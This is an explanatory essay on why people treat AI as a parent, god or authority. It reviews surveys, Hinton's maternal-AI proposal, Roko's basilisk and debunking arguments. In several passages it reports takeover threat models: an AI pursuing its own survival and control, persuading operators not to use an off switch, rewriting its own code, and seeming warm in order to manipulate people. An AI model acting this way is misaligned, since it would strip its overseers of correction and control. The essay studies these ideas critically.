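Evidence that religion makes people see AI as an authority is mixed. More religious participants were more likely to call chatbots trusted authorities on moral advice, which sounds like authority projection. But in the second study, this link was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

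The questionnaire may also have exaggerated some of the links. People reported how often they prayed, worshipped, and sought advice from AI and other sources, all on the same scale from "never" to "once a day or more". Anyone who tends to pick high numbers would score high on all of them. The correlations were lower for people's ratings of how religious they were, which used different response options.

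Zheng and colleagues conclude that religious people consult AI alongside other advisers, not in place of them. In one analysis, better access to other sources of advice was associated with asking AI more often, particularly among people who prayed and worshipped often. This suggests that they weren't using AI for lack of anyone else to ask, but the result didn't hold up when the team measured religion or interest in AI differently.

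Other surveys have found that religious people view AI more negatively. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two, a nationally representative survey of 1,021 Chileans and a survey of 411 religious Americans. The more religious Chileans were more anxious about AI, and the more religious Americans were more likely to see it as a threat. The paper suggests that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may partly explain this.

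These results are compatible with Zheng's. People often use technologies that they think are bad for society. A churchgoer might think that AI threatens human dignity and still ask a chatbot whether she treated her sister unfairly. People's answers to a question about AI's effect on the world may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will ask it for advice.

### Horoscopes and AI predictions

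A willingness to believe in hidden powers might matter more than religion. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people complete sham astrology and personality assessments and play an investment game. The participants then received invented predictions about how they would behave as investors, attributed to AI, astrology and personality psychology, and rated how believable each one was.

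People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI prediction. Those with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the AI prediction more valid. Each extra point on a paranormal belief scale, where scores ran from 15 to 95, went with 0.02 extra points on a seven-point validity rating. That is a difference of about 0.8 points between someone one standard deviation below the average belief score and someone one standard deviation above it. More analytical people were not clearly more or less likely to believe the predictions.

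Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that trust in AI can resemble superstition. But belief in the AI prediction was even more closely associated with belief in the personality psychology prediction, so some people may just find any description of themselves convincing. The team adjusted for gullibility, though a questionnaire is unlikely to capture all of it. People also rated favourable predictions 1.19 points more valid than unfavourable ones, a larger gap than the 0.66 points between AI and astrology.

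### Compensatory control

A person might look to a higher power for order instead of comfort. According to compensatory control theory, people dislike feeling that events are random, so when they feel unable to control their own lives, they put more faith in something outside themselves that seems to be in charge.

The name is easy to confuse with the compensation hypothesis, but the theories have different implications for AI. Someone looking for a substitute parent wants one that seems to care, while someone looking for order might be content with a strict government or a cold but highly competent AI system.

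Aaron Kay and his co-authors tested the theory in *God and the Government* (2008). In their best-known experiment, they used people's memories to make them feel more or less in control, then asked about their belief in God. Those who felt less in control believed more strongly in a God who controls events. The effect did not appear when the questions presented God as a creator, which suggests that people wanted control in particular and not just religious comfort. Other studies in the paper found that people who felt less in control defended their political system more strongly, and that lower personal control was associated with more support for government control across 67 nations.

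Kay, Shepherd and colleagues (2010), in *For God (or) country*, found that one source of order can make up for another. When people lost faith in their government, for example because of an unstable election, their faith in God rose, and when they lost faith in God, their faith in government rose. If AI can also provide a sense of order, people who lose faith in government or God might trust it more.

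But the original experiment on God did not replicate. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated it with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands (*Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, 2018). Threatening people's sense of control did not strengthen their belief in a controlling God, and the team found moderate to strong evidence that the effect was absent. The original experiment had only nine people in each group, and the team estimated that it had at most a 17% chance of detecting an effect of the size they considered realistic.

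A weaker form of the theory may still be true. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God, but there was no such link among the Dutch. Hoogeveen and colleagues had expected the countries to differ, partly because the Netherlands is less religious and has a stronger welfare state, so people there have other sources of security. Long-term insecurity may also affect belief in ways that a few minutes of remembering cannot.

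None of these experiments involved AI, so the idea that people would trust it more when they feel powerless is a guess. Feeling powerless could also make people trust AI less, because someone who worries that AI will take her job is likely to see it as one of the things she can't control.

### Does AI replace God?

If AI meets some of the same needs as religion, religion should decline as AI spreads. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this by comparing 68 countries between 2006 and 2019. In countries with many industrial robots, the share of people who called religion an important part of their daily lives fell by about 3% a decade. In countries with few robots, it hardly changed. Metropolitan areas in the United States showed a similar pattern, and other factors such as income did not explain it.

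They also used a survey that followed New Zealanders from 2009 to 2020. People whose jobs were one standard deviation above average in exposure to AI had 45% lower odds of believing in God. But the team measured exposure by how important programming was to each occupation, and programmers differ from other workers in many ways. When the team looked at changes within individuals over time, the link was tiny, with an odds ratio of 0.98.

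The team then studied 238 mostly Muslim employees of an Indonesian manufacturing plant that was introducing AI. Those who worked with it more were less religious when the team asked them again, even after the team adjusted for how religious they had been at the start. The study lasted only three weeks, which is too short to show whether the change was permanent.

To test whether AI causes a loss of faith, Jackson and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,400 people. Half read about three advances in AI, such as ChatGPT, and half about three advances in other sciences, such as a discovery about the brain and sign language. Everyone rated how much each advance increased or decreased their religious conviction. The ratings were 0.71 points lower for AI. The gap was 1.05 points among religious people and a statistically insignificant 0.19 points among the rest.

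People associated AI less with the laws of nature than they did other sciences, and in the team's analysis this accounted for the difference. Jackson and colleagues suggest that AI seems able to do things that people had thought only God could do. But the experiment compared AI with other sciences, so part of the difference could have arisen because reading about those sciences strengthened some people's faith. It also asked people to judge how the reading had affected them, and a believer unsettled by ChatGPT might report weaker conviction but still pray as usual.

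Even if automation weakens religious belief, it doesn't follow that AI takes God's place. Industrial robots can't comfort people, so the pattern across countries can't mean that people have found new attachment figures in them. Jackson and colleagues think that religion loses some of its practical use when technology can predict the weather and treat illness. In one of their supplementary studies, 76 executives who spent a day learning about AI came away more convinced that it gives humans "superhuman" abilities, which is closer to pride in human power than to submission to a machine.

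If AI were replacing God, people who had lost their faith would start taking to AI the fears, griefs and moral questions they used to take to God, and would do so more than people who had never believed. Jackson and colleagues did not measure this. They accept that religion also offers moral guidance and purpose, and might keep doing so even if machines take over its practical uses. In Zheng's surveys, the people who prayed most also asked AI for moral advice most often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is simply taking God's place.

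Both findings could be true, because they concern different kinds of contact with AI. Jackson's cross-national and New Zealand data end by 2020, when working with AI usually meant writing code rather than confiding in a chatbot. We can't use them to determine what happens to the faith of someone who talks to a chatbot every night.

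## Why do some AI researchers picture superintelligence as a parent, a god or a judge?

Some AI researchers have compared superintelligence to a parent. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. He wants developers to give AI something like a mother's concern for her baby. Others in and around the field have pictured superintelligence as a god, as a judge who punishes people for not helping it, or as humanity's child. Unlike a user who asks Claude for permission to sleep, most of them offer arguments, which we can assess without knowing about their relationships with their parents.

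### Hinton's argument

Hinton starts from the claim that people can't control a much smarter system by force. An AI agent that acts flexibly has to set itself subgoals, just as someone who wants to visit America must first get to an airport. Whatever its other goals, the agent can better achieve them if it continues to exist and gains more control, so Hinton expects any smart agent to pursue both. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he made this case in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan) quotes him on attempts to keep AI submissive: "They're going to have all sorts of ways to get around that."

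Hinton doesn't think an off switch would help. In an interview later that year, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that a much smarter system could talk the person operating the switch out of using it, perhaps by warning that without the system the electricity would fail and people would starve. Cutting the system off from the internet wouldn't help either, as long as it could still talk to someone. He concludes that a system much smarter than us will be able to take over if it wants to, so developers have to make sure it doesn't want to.

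He then asks where a less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one, and the only case he knows of is a baby and its mother. Evolution did much to make this possible. The mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she really does care about it.

The example also helps Hinton with a difficult problem. A superintelligent system might be able to rewrite its own code and delete its concern for people. He replies that most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off, even if crying would then stop bothering them, because they know their babies would suffer. An agent judges any change to itself by what it cares about now, so one that cares about people has a reason to keep caring.

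This argument is better than the many jokes about it suggest. If people can't keep power over something much smarter than they are, their safety depends on what it wants. Mothers show that a powerful being can want a helpless one to do well, and keep wanting that for years. The argument doesn't require AI to be female or every mother to be loving.

It assumes that somebody will build such a system. Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he thinks more powerful AI is inevitable because AI is already so useful.

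### From Las Vegas to Tenerife

At Ai4, Hinton called an AI that parents us "the only good outcome", though he admitted he didn't know how to build one, according to a CNN story that Fanatical Futurist (2025) reposted. He also said, "An assistant is someone you can fire. You can't fire your mother, thankfully." Boran's *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (2026) quotes part of this remark, and Pery's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology "Motherly Instincts"* dates it to the 2025 conference.

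Hinton kept returning to the idea in 2026 but sounded less sure. At a conference in Toronto in April, he called it "the best I can do here, so far". In September he told *The Atlantic* that we might be safer if AI's main concern were our well-being. But he added that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside when its task required it, and that "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

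In October Hinton spoke at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) introduces the talk by asking whether the answer is an AI mother instead of an obedient assistant. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which relies on the news agency EFE, reports that he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective drive that would survive the AI's changes to its own code. A year earlier he had said that a caring AI wouldn't want to make such changes. He may not have changed his mind much, because at Ai4 he had said only that "most" AI mothers would keep the instinct, and in the TMTPost interview he said that everyone was just guessing.

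He also supports ordinary ways of restraining AI, which suggests that he doesn't want people to simply hand control to a motherly AI. Ma reports that he wants the government to have independent evaluators test models. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In November he told Channel 4 News that we aren't working nearly hard enough on how to share the planet with superintelligence. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down.

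### Does a baby control its mother?

A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't decide where the family lives. She responds to its crying because she already wants it to be fed and comfortable. When a toddler wants to run into the road, a good mother stops him even if he objects. The example shows that a stronger being can care about a weaker one, but not that the weaker one is in charge. Hinton's remark in September that a benevolent superintelligence would often take control fits this reading better than his earlier talk of a baby controlling its mother.

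Evolution shaped maternal care over a vast number of generations, in which babies whose mothers neglected them often died. AI developers can test and retrain weaker systems, but they can't learn from repeated failures in this way with a superintelligence if the first serious failure is a disaster.

In Bowlby's account, a good mother is a secure base, so her child gradually needs her less. Hinton wrote on a slide in Toronto that AI should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". But people might never catch up with a superintelligence as a child eventually does with its mother, in which case their dependence on it would have no natural end.

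### Building in care

Hinton makes an engineering claim, that developers should build AI that cares about people, and a social claim, that people should accept a child's place. The two are easy to confuse. In attachment research terms, the engineering claim is about giving AI a caregiving system. It doesn't require people to become attached to AI or obey it, just as an old man whose nurse cares deeply about him is still free to dismiss her.

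According to Boran, the philosopher Paul Thagard rejects the engineering claim on the grounds that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Boran adds that machines can at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how they will behave when their incentives change. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes other critics who agree with Thagard that maternal AI is implausible but think the problem goes beyond biochemistry, partly because simulated emotion is strategic.

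Hinton could reply that he needs AI to protect people reliably, whether or not it feels anything, just as a chess program can beat us without feeling ambition. He also believes that current AI systems are conscious, though he acknowledges that most people disagree, so he has less reason than Thagard to think that real concern requires a body like ours.

The reply rebuts the claim that machines can't act protectively, but it doesn't fully answer Boran's worry. We trust a mother partly because we know something about why she cares, and because we know mothers have cared for their children at great sacrifice, even when nobody was watching. With an AI system, we might see only helpful behaviour, which a system that didn't care about us could also produce for as long as helping us served its goals.

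Developers could also train for the wrong thing. An article on illuminem suggests basing AI systems' training rewards on human well-being, much as hormones make a mother find her baby rewarding. But people's well-being is hard to measure, and how warm an AI system seems is a poor guide to it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots made people sadder to say goodbye without making them less lonely or depressed. A developer who rewarded signs of affection might get an AI that people find hard to leave even though it doesn't improve their well-being.

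Some critics attack Hinton's picture of mothers instead. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many women bond with their babies over time rather than immediately. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea of a ready-made maternal instinct and called it science. Boran calls the metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine and women's self-sacrifice as natural.

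Hinton can accept much of this, since "parent" would serve his argument as well as "mother", and according to CNN he said that social pressure helps make mothers care. But if care depends on experience and on what other people expect, developers would have to reproduce more than an instinct. Some parents also neglect or harm their children. Hinton answers that other AI mothers would have to restrain a rogue one. That would work only if the others were strong enough and didn't all share its flaw, and a shared flaw is hard to rule out if developers train them in similar ways.

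Hinton complains that people who talk about aligning AI with human values forget that those values conflict. He compares the task to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. But his proposal for a motherly AI faces the same problem, because an AI that loved everyone would still have to decide what to do when two people it loved wanted the same land.

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own approach, "objective-driven AI". LeCun would build systems that could act only to achieve the goals people gave them, within built-in guardrails. These would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with many simple rules such as "Don't run people over". He compares the guardrails to the drives that evolution built into animals,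 and notes that parental feeling can extend to other species, so that people protect helpless creatures they might otherwise eat.

LeCun and Hinton therefore agree that developers should build something like instincts into AI. LeCun wants to build in subservience, but Hinton thinks a superintelligence would escape it. Engineers can test many of LeCun's simple rules, because it is usually clear whether a robot has run someone over. It is much harder to write a rule against talking people into a bad decision, and Hinton has that danger in mind when he dismisses off switches.

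Pery objects on more practical grounds that AI companies have little incentive to build caring machines. He expects them to put safety second as long as they profit from holding people's attention and releasing products quickly. He would rather impose legal duties of loyalty and strict liability on them. Hinton also wants more regulation, so he and Pery mostly disagree about what to emphasise.

### Taking a child's place

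Hinton also makes the social claim. "We need to think of AIs as our mothers and us as the babies," he said in Toronto. He told TMTPost that technology leaders wouldn't like this idea, because they picture themselves as the boss and AI as a brilliant assistant who does the work while they take the credit.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN, "I think that's the wrong way to frame it." She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025) reports her view that people must stay in control from the beginning.

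Hinton's best reply is that Li is asking for something people won't be able to have. If a superintelligence can take control whenever it likes, insisting on human control won't protect anyone's dignity, and a system that chooses to respect that dignity would be better. But Li's objection still has force, because dignity is worth something even to people who are perfectly safe. A competent adult whose loving mother still chose her job and her husband would have a legitimate complaint. Hinton's argument also applies only to AI much smarter than we are, so it gives nobody a reason to act like a baby toward current systems.

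This is why the remark about firing one's mother is unsettling. A child is lucky not to be able to fire its mother, since it would probably do so on impulse and soon regret it. But adults who can't dismiss a system have to rely on its developers having got its motives right. It would be good for such a system to care, but it doesn't follow that people should ever hand decisions to it, a question AI company leaders disputed publicly in November 2026.

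Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded OpenAI, made the comparison with parents before Hinton did. He has said he would like advanced AI to feel toward people somewhat as parents feel toward their children. This is an engineering claim about what AI should want, and it leaves open the social question of how people should treat AI.

### A hidden protector

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a dozen possible futures with superintelligence in *Life 3.0* (2017). In one, the AI is a "protector god" that knows almost everything and can do almost anything. It makes people happier, but intervenes only in ways that let them keep feeling in control of their lives, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. In another, the AI is a benevolent dictator, and everyone knows it is in charge.

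Tegmark offers these as possibilities to think about, not as recommendations. The protector god would spare people the indignity of being openly treated as children. But people would be wrong about who was in charge, and the AI would have to let some avoidable suffering happen to stay hidden. Anyone who suspected that such an AI existed could ask why it allowed suffering, as believers have long asked about a good God.

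The AI mother Hinton imagines would at least be visible, so people could argue with her and learn from how she answered. They couldn't correct a protector they didn't know about. They could turn to it when frightened only if they already believed in it, which would put them in much the same position as people who pray.

### A god to worship and a judge to fear

The engineer Anthony Levandowski used religious language literally. He founded a church, Way of the Future, which told the American tax authorities that it would worship "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", according to Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In November 2023 he announced he was restarting it and said a "couple thousand people" had joined him.

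In 2017 he said that he didn't mean a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes. But if something is a billion times smarter than the smartest human, he asked, "what else are you going to call it?" One could also call it a very intelligent machine. When he relaunched the church, he said that such systems could "maybe help us and guide us". Help and guidance are much closer than intelligence to what a believer or a child hopes for, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee them.

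Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a superintelligence acts as a judge. A user called Roko posted it on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The superintelligence's purpose is to benefit humanity, and it can do more good the sooner it exists. To give people in the past a reason to work as hard as possible to create it, it tortures everyone who could have helped and didn't, including those who heard about the idea and ignored it. Epstein calls this "AI hell" and reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned discussion of the thought experiment.

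The argument has a serious gap. Once the AI exists, torturing people can't make it have been built sooner, so it would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Defenders have to assume that it would do so anyway, because people could have predicted the torture and acted on that prediction. Even then, the threat works only on people who take it seriously, and an AI has no reason to threaten those who would ignore it.

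The basilisk is a strange judge because it cares about only one thing a person did. Someone who spent her life nursing the sick would be as guilty as anyone else. Freud described a father who protects his children as well as punishing them, and the basilisk shares the punishing side. Epstein thinks the idea has been more influential than Way of the Future, but he doesn't say how many people believe it, and he allows that many who imagine such scenarios may not be serious. People can also be disturbed by a thought experiment without worshipping the thing in it.

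### AI as humanity's child

Some writers instead picture AI as humanity's child. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as the offspring of our minds. He expected them to outgrow us and thought we should welcome this, as parents welcome their children's success, even though humanity in its present form might eventually fade away. The economist Robin Hanson has similarly argued that much of the fear of AI is fear of descendants who will differ from us. He points out that our ancestors would also have disliked many of our values, and that AI systems that people build and train will inherit much from human culture.

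Hinton told the Ai4 audience, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Moravec accepts replacement because he regards our replacements as family.

If AI is our mother, it holds both the power and the duty, and people mainly have needs. If AI is our child, people hold the power at first and have a duty to raise it well. The power later passes to the child, and the parents are supposed to let go. The child's duty to its parents is much less clear. We generally think grown children should help parents who can no longer cope, but this duty is weaker than a mother's duty to her baby, and many people neglect it.

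In one respect, though, ageing parents are a better model for humanity than babies. A woman who manages the affairs of her father with dementia has as much power over him as a mother has over a small child. But he had a life and opinions before she took over, and these ought to guide her decisions. Unlike a baby, humanity would also already have laws, religions and plans of its own when a superintelligence arrived.

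Hanson's comparison with earlier generations has limits. Human children may disagree with their parents about politics or religion, but they have much the same bodies and needs, and an AI system need not share any of these needs. Parents who accept that their children will outlive them also don't usually accept that their children may kill them.

### Religious patterns and personal motives

The religion scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that visions like Moravec's follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Their writers felt alienated from a world divided between good and evil. They expected God to replace it with a perfect one, where the faithful would have new bodies that never decay. In the AI version, the limits of biology take the place of evil, intelligent machines bring about the new world, and people escape death by copying their minds into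 computers.

Some people understand the arrival of advanced AI in religious terms. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon who hopes that technology will transform humanity, told Epstein that he sees the resurrection of the dead and the coming technological singularity as "the same thing". RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) repeats an OpenAI researcher's description of developers who think that building human-level AI "will cause a rapture", though this is one person's account of what others believe.

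Geraci's pattern fits Hinton much less well. Hinton doesn't promise eternal life or a perfect world, and his AI mother is mainly a way to avoid extinction. A loose enough version of the pattern would also fit almost anyone who expects technology to change everything, whether or not they are right. Even if these visions resemble older religious ones, the resemblance doesn't show where any particular person got the idea. Whether a religious origin would count against the idea is a separate question.

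Some commentators hint at personal motives. Rogelberg's article on Hinton begins with a joke about Freud, and Harrison Dupré's appears under the heading "Mommy Issues". Epstein suggests that people in technology retell religious stories because they fear death and want to feel in control. That may be true of some of them, but he doesn't show it for anyone in particular. There is no evidence that Hinton's proposal came from his relationship with his mother, that Levandowski was looking for a father, or that the people who worried about the basilisk had strict parents.

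Hinton's other metaphors also make the Freudian reading less likely. He has compared AI to a cute tiger cub that might kill its owner when it grows up, and more recently to alien beings. Someone who needed to see AI as his mother would have little reason to keep describing it as a tiger. He seems to pick whichever image makes his point, and he uses the image of a mother to explain how something powerful could be safe.

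He made this sort of diagnosis himself in the TMTPost interview, when he described the wish to remain AI's boss as "a sort of classic male view of the world". But Fei-Fei Li, who is a woman, also wants people to stay in control.

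## Does a childhood or religious origin discredit a belief about superintelligence?

Commentators who trace ideas about superintelligence to a fear of death or a need for a mother usually want to discredit those ideas as well as explain them. A woman who expects superintelligent AI to look after humanity might agree that the AI she imagines is a lot like her father. That doesn't make her wrong, but if the resemblance is the only cause of her expectation, she has no good reason for it.

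### What an origin can and can't show

Philosophers call this kind of criticism a genealogical debunking argument. Srinivasan (2015), in *Genealogy of Belief*, describes such arguments as moving from a premise about what caused a belief to a negative conclusion about its standing. They work when the cause would have produced the belief just as readily if the belief were false. The belief then loses whatever support that cause seemed to give it. Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, notes that this form of argument is familiar. People use it whenever they stop believing a rumour because it came from someone who makes things up.

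*The Epistemology of Genealogies* (McBrayer, 2018) borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, who imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that she believes this only because of the pill should stop relying on the belief, even though Napoleon did lose. A historian who has studied the battle can keep the belief after learning she took the pill, because she has plenty of other evidence.

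The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief as false just because of where it came from. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this to attack smoking bans elsewhere. The argument was bad because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, no matter who banned it first.

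Boudry thinks origins matter much more when such evidence is missing. People at a séance may believe in ghosts because the glass on a Ouija board spells out words. They should doubt that belief once they learn that their own tiny, unnoticed muscle movements push the glass. The explanation removes their reason for believing in ghosts, though it doesn't prove that there are none.

McBrayer uses a car's fuel gauge to show what we can infer from a belief's origin. A driver believes the tank is full because the gauge reads full. If a friend finds that the gauge works, the driver has more reason to believe it. If the friend finds that someone has cut the wire between the tank and the gauge, the driver should stop believing that the tank is full, but shouldn't conclude that it is empty. That conclusion would follow only if the gauge worked backwards. People who reject a belief because of its childhood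 origin often treat an origin that is unconnected to the truth, like the gauge with the cut wire, as evidence that the belief is false.

### Freud's illusions and Plantinga's reply

Freud called a belief rooted in a wish an illusion, but he allowed that an illusion could turn out to be true. One of his examples was a poor girl who imagines that a prince will come for her, which has occasionally happened. Another was the alchemists' wish to make gold, and physicists have since made tiny amounts of it from other metals. But Freud found it odd that religion promises a kind providence, a just world and a life after death, exactly as people would want. He admitted that his own hopes might also be illusions, but in a passage that appears in Peped's *Extract* (2017), he said that his illusions, unlike religious ones, could be corrected by experience.

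The philosopher Alvin Plantinga answered Freud in *The F&M Complaint Revisited* (F and M are Freud and Marx), part of the book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). He thinks a belief's warrant, the quality that turns a true belief into knowledge, depends heavily on its origin, and he doesn't accuse Freud of the genetic fallacy. *Plantinga on warrant* (Swinburne, 2001) lists the conditions for warrant. The belief must come from mental faculties that are working properly in the sort of environment they are meant for, and their design must aim at truth and be likely to reach it.

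Plantinga argues that Freud therefore has to show two things. The first is that belief in God comes from wishing. Christianity teaches that people are sinners who deserve punishment, which few would wish for, and many people dislike the thought of a God who watches everything they do. Believers don't report believing because they want to, but a Freudian can always answer that the wish is unconscious. The only evidence Plantinga can find in Freud is that young people often lose their faith when their father's authority breaks down. But if faith came from a need for protection, we might expect them to need God more at that point.

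Freud would also have to show that this particular wish doesn't aim at truth. God might have given people a longing for him so that they would come to know him, as Augustine believed. Freud can rule this out only by assuming that God doesn't exist, so his criticism shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't share that assumption. Plantinga (2001) generalises the point in *Rationality and public evidence*, arguing that every plausible objection to the rationality of Christian belief depends on an objection to its truth.

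This is a good defence against the charge that believers must be irrational, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe. A longing for God would be unsurprising even if he did not exist, since all children start out helpless and most have parents.

The first half of Plantinga's reply also applies to beliefs about superintelligence. Anyone who says such a belief comes from childhood has to show it, and many of these beliefs, such as the expectation that AI will kill everyone, are not what people would wish for. The second half doesn't apply, because God, if he exists, could have planted the wish for a heavenly parent, but no superintelligence existed to plant a wish for an artificial one. Evolution may have made children fairly good at sensing whether the adults around them care, but that ability evolved in conditions very different from talking to a chatbot. The people who design a chatbot's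 effect on its users may aim to satisfy customers, whether or not those customers end up with true beliefs about the chatbot.

### What a feeling of being cared for is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much such a feeling should count. Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.3 probability that an AI system is benevolent, meaning that it would protect people's interests even if nobody could make it do so. She talks to the system and feels cared for. Suppose also that users feel this with probability 0.9 if the system is benevolent, and with the same probability if it isn't. The probability that it is benevolent, given her feeling, is then

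(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.27 ÷ 0.90 = 0.3.

The feeling shouldn't change her estimate, because she was equally likely to have it whether or not the system was benevolent. If it had made her nearly certain of benevolence, she should go back to 0.3. She shouldn't go down to zero, because the feeling isn't evidence against benevolence either. For the same reason, a user who feels nothing should also stay at 0.3.

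The answer changes if the feeling is more likely with one kind of system than with the other. In each row of this table, the user starts at 0.3 and then feels cared for.

| Situation | Chance of the feeling if benevolent | Chance of the feeling if not | Probability of benevolence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody has trained the system to seem warm** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| **Some training for warmth** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
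| **Thorough training for warmth** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| **Manipulative systems try harder to seem warm** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

The numbers are invented, but the first three rows show what training can do. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If people prefer warm answers, this training will tend to make every system seem warm, including those that would not protect anyone. As those systems become warmer, feeling cared for becomes weaker evidence that a system would protect the user, and eventually it is no evidence at all.

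Developers can already adjust warmth directly, as Kirk and colleagues did in their month-long trial. How sad a user felt when the trial ended depended partly on which version of the model the researchers had assigned her. In McBrayer's terms, training for warmth disconnects the gauge from the tank. Developers might still succeed in making a system that both seems caring and is, but the user can't tell from her feelings whether they have.

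The last row describes a backwards gauge, where feeling cared for really is a bad sign. This could arise if benevolent systems sometimes told people unwelcome things and manipulative ones never did. The companion apps that made users feel guilty for leaving show that a company can use apparent affection to keep people talking, but not that warm systems are generally worse than cold ones.

The invented numbers would be hard to replace with real ones. McBrayer describes a similar difficulty with the theory that people believe in gods because their minds are too quick to detect other beings. This tendency is fairly reliable if we count every time it correctly detects other people, but very unreliable if we count only ghosts, goblins and gods. Feeling cared for may likewise be a decent sign that parents and friends care about us but a poor sign that a chatbot does, and nobody has a record of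 how reliable the feeling is with superintelligence.

A critic might also object that the user's upbringing could have influenced the 0.3 she started with. The objection is fair because Bayes' theorem is only a rule for revising a starting probability. Someone who learns to ignore a warm feeling may still have started out hopeful or gloomy for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

### Hope, fear and dismissal

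Debunking arguments apply to any attitude toward superintelligence, including the critic's own. People who are afraid of dying would hope for an AI that could cure ageing whether or not anyone could build one, so the strength of their hope isn't evidence that one will be built. The biology of ageing bears on whether ageing can be cured, and people who don't mind dying can assess it too.

The same goes for fear. Valentine, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, says he had used "the fear of the end of the world like an addictive drug". In a 2022 essay on LessWrong, he suggested that many of its readers did the same. On his account, they have a pain unrelated to AI that they can't bear to feel. Thinking hard about AI doom distracts them from the pain and seems to explain it, so they return to the subject whenever the pain comes back.

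Valentine argued that anyone whose heart pounds at the thought of superintelligence isn't seeing their situation accurately, because a pounding heart prepares a person to fight or run within minutes, and neither would help against superintelligence. He advised such people to notice the fear in their bodies, a little at a time, instead of trying to think their way out of it. He allowed that the arguments for danger might be entirely correct, but claimed that people who hadn't dealt with their fear couldn't see the real problem clearly and would make it worse.

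Some readers said the essay described them well, and one of these still thought AI might kill everyone. Others expected AI to wipe out humanity but said the essay didn't describe them at all. One even worried about not being frightened enough. A few comments aren't enough to establish how common the pattern is, but they show that people can expect disaster without the distress Valentine describes, and can keep expecting it after the distress has gone.

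Other readers attacked the reasoning. One imagined a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless he finds the five-digit code that opens the door. Nothing he does in the next few minutes will decide whether he lives, but he is in real danger. Another reader replied that panic wouldn't help him find the code. Both seem right, so a pounding heart may be a good reason to calm down without being evidence that there is no danger.

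Another complaint was that one could say the same to anyone who cares about anything, even a baseball fan, and treat any disagreement as a symptom. Plantinga makes this complaint about Freud, whose followers could take an indignant denial as confirmation. Valentine did something similar when he wrote that the need to hear an answer about the real AI problem came from the addiction.

Several critics accepted part of the essay's argument. They agreed that fear often leads to bad decisions, and that some people's terror of AI may have other causes. But they disagreed that people must deal with their fear before they can do useful work, since many have done good work while frightened. One reader suggested giving a frightened group and a calm group the same research problem to see which made more progress. That would be a useful test of whether fear helps people work, but it wouldn't show whether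 AI is dangerous.

People who confidently dismiss superintelligence may also have personal reasons. Plantinga notes that believers can apply Freud's kind of diagnosis to unbelievers, since St Paul held that unbelief comes from suppressing the truth. Similarly, a man who hates depending on anyone might dismiss superintelligence because he can't stand the thought of being at its mercy. This would fit an avoidant person, but it is a guess, and the surveys give it little support, since they found almost no link between avoidance and trust in AI.

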